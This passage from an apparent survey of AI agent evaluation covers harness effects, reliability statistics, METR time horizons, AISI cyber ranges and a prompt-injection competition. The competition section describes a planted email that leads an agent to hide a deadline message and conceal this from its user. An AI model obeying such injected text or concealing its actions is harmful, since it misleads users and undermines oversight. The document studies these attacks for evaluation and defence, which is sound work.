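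Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so in a safety test it makes the model look safer. An agent that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, assuming the grader is right. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the evaluator may also have given it clumsy tools, too little time or a prompt that it refused. An evaluator who treats every failure as inability could clear a model that becomes dangerous as soon as someone builds a better harness for it, even if the model itself doesn't change. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

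How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. A lone amateur with a subscription would call for very different tests from an intelligence agency with its own engineers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents that set out developers' safety procedures, assesses whether a developer's elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. It gave 50% on this criterion to one developer that had named prompt engineering, further training and the use of tools, but had not explained why these were enough or connected them to what an attacker might do.

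*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. These are expert judgements, and they don't measure the size of the underestimate. It probably varies a great deal between tests, but evaluators can at least report what they tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

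Evaluators can also help an agent too much. If they give it complete instructions for an attack, the test partly measures whether the agent can follow instructions, which is informative only if a real attacker would have them.

### Five settings and 18,240 runs

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used four scientific tasks to test how much such choices matter compared with the model itself. In each task, a coding agent had access to specialist models, which are AI systems that other researchers had trained for one scientific job. Three tasks required the agent to find the right specialist model and write code to run it correctly. These were estimating the redshift of galaxies (how much their light has stretched on its way to Earth) from images, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on), and predicting how RNA molecules fold.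 The fourth was a set of multiple-choice questions on astronomy, where the specialist was worse than the agent's own general model, so the right decision was to ignore it.

The researchers varied five settings:

- The information in the prompt, from no help, through the name of the specialist model and instructions for loading it, to a full recipe for the task (four levels).
- Whether the model reasoned before acting, and whether it could see that reasoning later (three levels).
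- How firmly the prompt told the agent to check its own answer (four levels).
- The time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- The size of the model, with three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each one five times on each task, for 8,640 runs. They also repeated parts of the experiment with two other models and with an extra tool, which brought the total to 18,240 runs.

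Each run on the first three tasks was scored by how much of the gap between the general model and the specialist it closed. If the general model alone scores B, the specialist scores R and the agent scores S, the result is (S − B) / (R − B). This is 0 if the agent only matches the general model and 1 if it matches the specialist.

About 54% of the variance in these scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the other 46% from changing it. This calculation leaves out runs that finished but did little better than a trivial answer, and including them raises the share from repetition to about 61%. A study that compared more extreme configurations would have found more variation between them and a smaller share from chance. Still, the noise was large. On the redshift task, the 95% confidence interval around the average of five runs typically extended, in each direction, about 92% of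 the distance from a trivial answer's score to the specialist's.

Information had the largest effect of the five settings. The researchers measured each effect as the gap between the best and worst average score across a setting's levels, divided by the typical spread of repeated runs. The effect of information ranged from 1.45 to 1.93 across the three tasks, compared with 0.17 to 1.25 for model size and 0.14 to 0.26 for time. More information also made runs cheaper and faster, and it made the agents' predictions of their own scores more accurate.

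The highest level of information was a full recipe, which partly explains this result. On the redshift task, every finished run with the recipe matched the specialist's score, while around 90% of finished runs with no help failed to make a genuine attempt. With only the instructions for loading the model, between 66% and 76% still failed to do so, depending on the time limit. The ranking also changed with the model, as the time limit had the largest effect on all three tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, followed by information. It is safer to conclude only that a prompt can matter more than a much larger model.

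The settings also affected one another. With more time, the smallest model finished more runs but its average score fell, while the largest model improved on both measures. Part of the fall came from weak runs that would have timed out under shorter limits but now submitted an answer. The fall disappeared when the researchers compared only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit.

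Telling the agent to check its work had little effect. The share of runs that compared the answer with reference data rose from 19% with no instruction to 22% with the strictest one. A tool that scored the agent's work on request roughly tripled that share, and scores rose as well. But the tool used the true answers, which no real user could provide, so the gain is an upper limit on what better checking could achieve.

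On the astronomy questions, 99.8% of runs used the inferior specialist. Average accuracy was 68.5%, while the general models scored 96.7% when they answered directly without tools. The agent setup made the system less accurate than the model inside it, so a test of the agent alone would have understated the model's knowledge.

### One success, or success every time

Whether variation between runs matters depends on how the agent is used. A criminal whose agent fails to break into a company can often try again, and one success may be enough. An airline needs its agent to handle every customer's booking correctly. Evaluators use pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, for the first situation and pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, for the second.

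Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent run, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³ = 34.3%. With ten runs, the figures are more than 99.99% and 2.8%. A developer could truthfully quote either measure, so readers need to know which one it is and how many runs it assumes.

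These formulas apply to a single task and give wrong results when applied to the average success rate over a whole benchmark. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 70%, because repeated runs don't change which tasks it solves.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from n runs, of which c succeeded. The usual method considers every possible group of k runs among the n. The share of groups containing only successes estimates pass^k, and the share containing at least one success estimates pass@k. Seven successes in ten runs give 120 groups of three, of which 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimates are 29.2% for pass^3 and 99.2% for pass@3. Putting the observed 0.7 straight into the formulas would, on average, overestimate pass^k and underestimate pass@k.

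### What ten runs can show

Expensive tests are often run ten times, including those on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Two sets of ten runs on cyber ranges ended with 3 and 6 successes. That difference could easily be luck, even though the second score is twice the first.

Chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 3 successes in 10 runs and 6 in 10. If both sets of runs had the same underlying success rate, the probability of a gap at least this large, given 9 successes in 20 runs overall, would be 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. That is far above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need 40 to 50 runs in each set.

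Ten runs are too few for the test to show whether the two success rates differ, which is a problem if a decision depends on whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without once doing something harmful, such as deleting a customer's data. If the true rate of this failure is r, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

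(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%. After ten clean runs, the exact upper bound is 26%. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, and one failure would raise that to about 4,700. An agent that handled 100,000 jobs a month with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cause about 100 failures a month.

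The rule is also optimistic. Three thousand repetitions of one task show how the agent performs on that task, with that prompt and that harness. They provide very little evidence about situations the evaluator never thought to include, where many of the worst failures probably occur.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Two agents with the same 60% average success rate may be very different to work with, because the average doesn't measure how consistent each one is. One might always fail on the same kind of request, which its owner could send to a person instead. The other might approve a customer's refund on three of five attempts and reject the identical request on the other two.

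*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a better description of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (how bad its failures are). The paper defines twelve measures across these four categories and applies them to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

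The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, using the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Another team had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents to rate their own confidence and used an AI judge to check for broken rules.

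Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

Consistency was a weak point for every model. The measure for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1 and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. At p = 0.7 it is 0.16. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. With so few runs, the measure can overstate consistency. An agent with a true success rate of one half will average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, so the published figures are, if anything, slightly too high.

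Most agents were robust to broken tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. Ordinary customers routinely vary their wording in this way.

Recent models have become more predictable in one sense, because their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate. When an agent claims 80% confidence, it is right nearer to 80% of the time. But to be useful as a warning, stated confidence also has to distinguish tasks the agent will fail from those it will complete. Recent models have become better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse.

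To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. The researchers keep this measure out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. A plain success rate also hides rule violations and the severity of failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which web agents breached policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. It also points out that a coding agent gets the same failing score whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch of a project.

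One objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve, since an agent that never fails is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks. Their answer is convincing for now. However, their evidence for slow progress is narrower than the headline claim, because it comes from two benchmarks with one harness each. A better harness might improve reliability too, given how much the harness changed the results on ARC-AGI-3. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could, so some agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

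### What a score costs

A developer can often raise an agent's score by spending more on longer runs, repeated attempts or a more expensive model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that leaderboards should show cost next to accuracy. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000.

On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. On a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30%, and its o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Whether three points are worth five times the price depends on the buyer, but a ranking by accuracy alone leaves out the price.

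The leaderboard presents this choice as a Pareto frontier, which contains only the agents that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier in just one of the nine benchmarks. Prices change quickly, and OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also report the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, which developers charge for. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but only one of eight when it was measured in dollars. All these models are now more than a year old, so the rankings are less useful today than the case for reporting cost.

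The paper's abstract also states that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. In the detailed results, accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra effort made no difference, we would expect at least 18 such results, so the finding is better evidence that extra effort didn't reliably help than that it did harm.

In a safety test, an agent that fails to complete an attack on a budget of $10 may succeed on $1,000, and a reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell how much an attacker would have to spend. Cost also limits how often evaluators can repeat a test. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $1.84 on average. At that price, the 3,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $5,500. A single evaluation of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, so ten repetitions at one setting would have cost at least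 $170,000.

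## Measuring capability by the length of tasks an agent completes

A benchmark score of 60% doesn't show how hard the tasks were, and a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best agents once they score close to 100%. METR tried to solve both problems by using the time a skilled human needs to complete a task as the measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-2 (2019) had a time horizon of two seconds, and the best agents of 2026 have horizons of many hours.

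### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

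METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that is less affected by one very slow person. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a fail. If a task produced a graded score, the pass mark represented human performance. The last step was to fit a curve to each agent's results:

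success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, taken from the human timings, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β are those that best fit the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is σ(0), or 50%. Each doubling of the task length subtracts β from the number inside σ.

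METR estimated, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. σ equals 0.8 when its input is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.386. The difference between log₂ 289 and log₂ 27 is 3.42, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. The curve then predicts about 71% success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task.

This illustration uses only two published points, while METR fits its curve to all the runs. But it shows that the agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. The agent can complete some tasks longer than its horizon of nearly five hours, and it fails many that are much shorter.

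### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and moved the tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software. The first five values below come from that release, and the last two were added later.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
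| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR also published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they treat runs where the agent cheated.

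The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so researchers summarise the trend as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues first estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Later estimates depend heavily on which models and tasks they include.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old values for models before 2023 |
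| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold. Progress may have sped up after 2023, but the change of tasks also contributed to the difference. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of the models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

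A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

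GPT-4 started near the bottom of this easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, which may explain some of the rapid growth between them. It can't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with a horizon more than five times as long, a doubling about every four months. This compares only two models with wide error bars, but it suggests that the easy stretch was not the only reason for the fast pace.

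In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat (METR, 2026). This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for recent models in the table are somewhat too high.

### Why the measure is at its ceiling

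To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks long enough for the agent to fail about half of them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite run 16 hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described the suite as "now nearly saturated". In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

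The data on human times for long tasks are also poor. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people is expensive, since one attempt at a 30-hour task takes most of a working week and may fail. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the original tasks succeeded, excluding the very short tasks.

METR calculates that about 80% of its task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

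With so few long tasks, small analytical choices have large effects. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, which flattens its curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The curve had become steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Separately, METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes because this removed a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

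METR published a major update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

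The longer tasks should raise the ceiling. But Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, so the doubt about human times probably remains.

### Objections, and METR's replies

Few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite the gap was almost elevenfold. METR replies that the two measures grow at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days in the original paper. It predicts a similar trend at higher reliability, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The similar growth rates are a good reason to use the 50% horizon to track the pace of progress, but employers can't use it to determine how long a task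 an agent can do dependably.

A model's chance of success on an individual task at its 50% horizon can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR gives these figures alongside its earlier estimate of the model's horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes.

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that, on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR says a "two-hour task" means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. That makes the number easier to interpret, but a manager who reads it as two hours of an experienced employee's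 work will greatly overestimate what the agent can do.

METR accepts that software tasks do not represent all work. Its tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR has also found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, although the horizons differ greatly between fields.

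Records from inside AI companies provide a harder test. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. These gains are large, but the October rates still imply a 50% horizon of at most a few hours, whereas METR had already estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

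In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times as long. METR didn't produce those extrapolations, which convert a general index of AI capability into time horizons. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. If the companies estimated task lengths for their own experienced staff, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it, and messier work is a likely reason for the rest.

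Another criticism is that the small number of tasks makes the chart easy to distort. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A developer that trained a model on similar work could extend the model's horizon, even unintentionally. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

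Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's result. This reasoning holds if the tasks are unrepresentative by chance, but not if developers increasingly train on tasks like METR's, which would favour newer models and make the trend too steep.

### How forecasters and policy writers use the number

The most common use of the trend is to extrapolate it. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that agents would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 is 3.8 doublings short of that target. Agents would reach it in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. Neither date accounts for uncertainty in the 12-hour figure or for a change in the trend.

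Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when she had joined METR, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, one doubling short of her prediction. She doesn't take that figure literally because the interval around it is wide, but she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

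Others use the trend to predict when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The forecast *METR Time Horizons* converts recent growth into a tenfold increase per year and suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, although it expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. These forecasts assume that progress on tidy software tasks will carry over to other work, but METR's chart can't establish that it will.

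Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks, and discusses the chart's implications for forward-looking policy. The trend matters to lawmakers because a rule that takes two years to pass will apply to much more capable agents than those tested when it was drafted.

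METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limitations that the horizon refers to human labour, and that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean, as some people assume, that an agent can work unsupervised for 12 hours. Nor does it mean that the agent can replace someone for a day and a half, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can grade.

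The horizon is also a poor basis for a precise legal or safety threshold. If a rule required extra safeguards at a horizon of 16 hours, a regulator could not tell from METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 whether the model had reached it. The regulator could use the trend to decide when to start preparing, but would need to test the dangerous ability directly before deciding whether a particular model requires the safeguards.

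## Testing for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised actions

The most direct way to find out whether an agent is dangerous is to give it a dangerous task in a safe environment and see whether it succeeds. Evaluators test separately for two other dangers. A helpful assistant can do damage if a stranger takes control of it, and an agent with a legitimate task can take steps that nobody authorised.

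### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) long relied on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the challenges are unrealistic and take little account of how defenders monitor a network.

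AISI therefore built cyber ranges, where the agent has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Many of METR's figures for long tasks are also estimates rather than measured times.

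In each run, AISI tells the agent to attack, lets it use up to 100 million tokens, and records how many steps it completes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.5 later finished 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With ten runs each, chance could explain any of the differences between 2, 3 and 6 completed runs. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

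A failure on a range can be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview at first couldn't finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided no evidence about its skill with industrial systems. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version finished this range in 3 of 10 runs.

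Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms that would get a real intruder thrown out. AISI confirmed in July 2026 that its ranges still had these limits. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

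### A harder range, and how long it lasted

AISI's next major range, "Zero Energy", was meant to be much harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, whose designers planted a chain of weaknesses, Zero Energy has no planted route, so the agent has to find its own.

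AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had solved it.

| Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
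| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate on this range above about 78%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a series of runs without a failure. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation here, though it was for the smaller differences on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

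GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a good reason not to generalise from one range to another. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but it never solved Zero Energy. An evaluator with only The Last Ones, the older range, could not have predicted that failure, because The Last Ones contained nothing like Zero Energy's defences.

Zero Energy still falls well short of a real, defended company. It had no security team and nobody responding to the attack. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A fault in the set-up let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI plans to correct this and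 to test agents that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The simulation had no defenders, but this is less reassuring than it first appears for companies that have no team watching their own networks.

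### Can an outsider hijack the agent?

A model receives tool results as text, in much the same form as its user's instructions, so it may treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. The attacker only has to leave text where the agent will read it, such as on a website, in a document or in a code comment.

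*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that tested 13 models for this vulnerability. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with AISI and several developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis method. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools for fields such as shopping and healthcare, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

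In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox and must use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. The organisers required concealment because most users read only the final reply, not the long record of tool calls behind it.

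The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. They succeeded at least once against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. In the main rounds, at least one attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with specialised tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents.

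Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this type, because the attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is far more than a real attacker would know. The bound doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several exchanges, since the attacker had only one message to work with. The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid it well enough to count in only about half of those. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. These figures, which include unconcealed actions, are more relevant to a company that wants to know how often an agent might leak its data, since a leak does damage whether or not the agent conceals it.

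The rates also depend on the choice of denominator, because they count every attempt that nobody submitted for judging as a failure. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which about 12.8% succeeded. Counting the rest as failures is probably right in most cases, but it makes the published rates depend partly on how much participants experimented. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployed agent will be hijacked. Participants saw the models under random false names, which reduced the risk that they would concentrate on a famous one. This precaution matters because the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the competition ranked models from all three companies.

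More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and the rate of successful attacks was −0.31, which with 13 models could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The developer's training seems to matter more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

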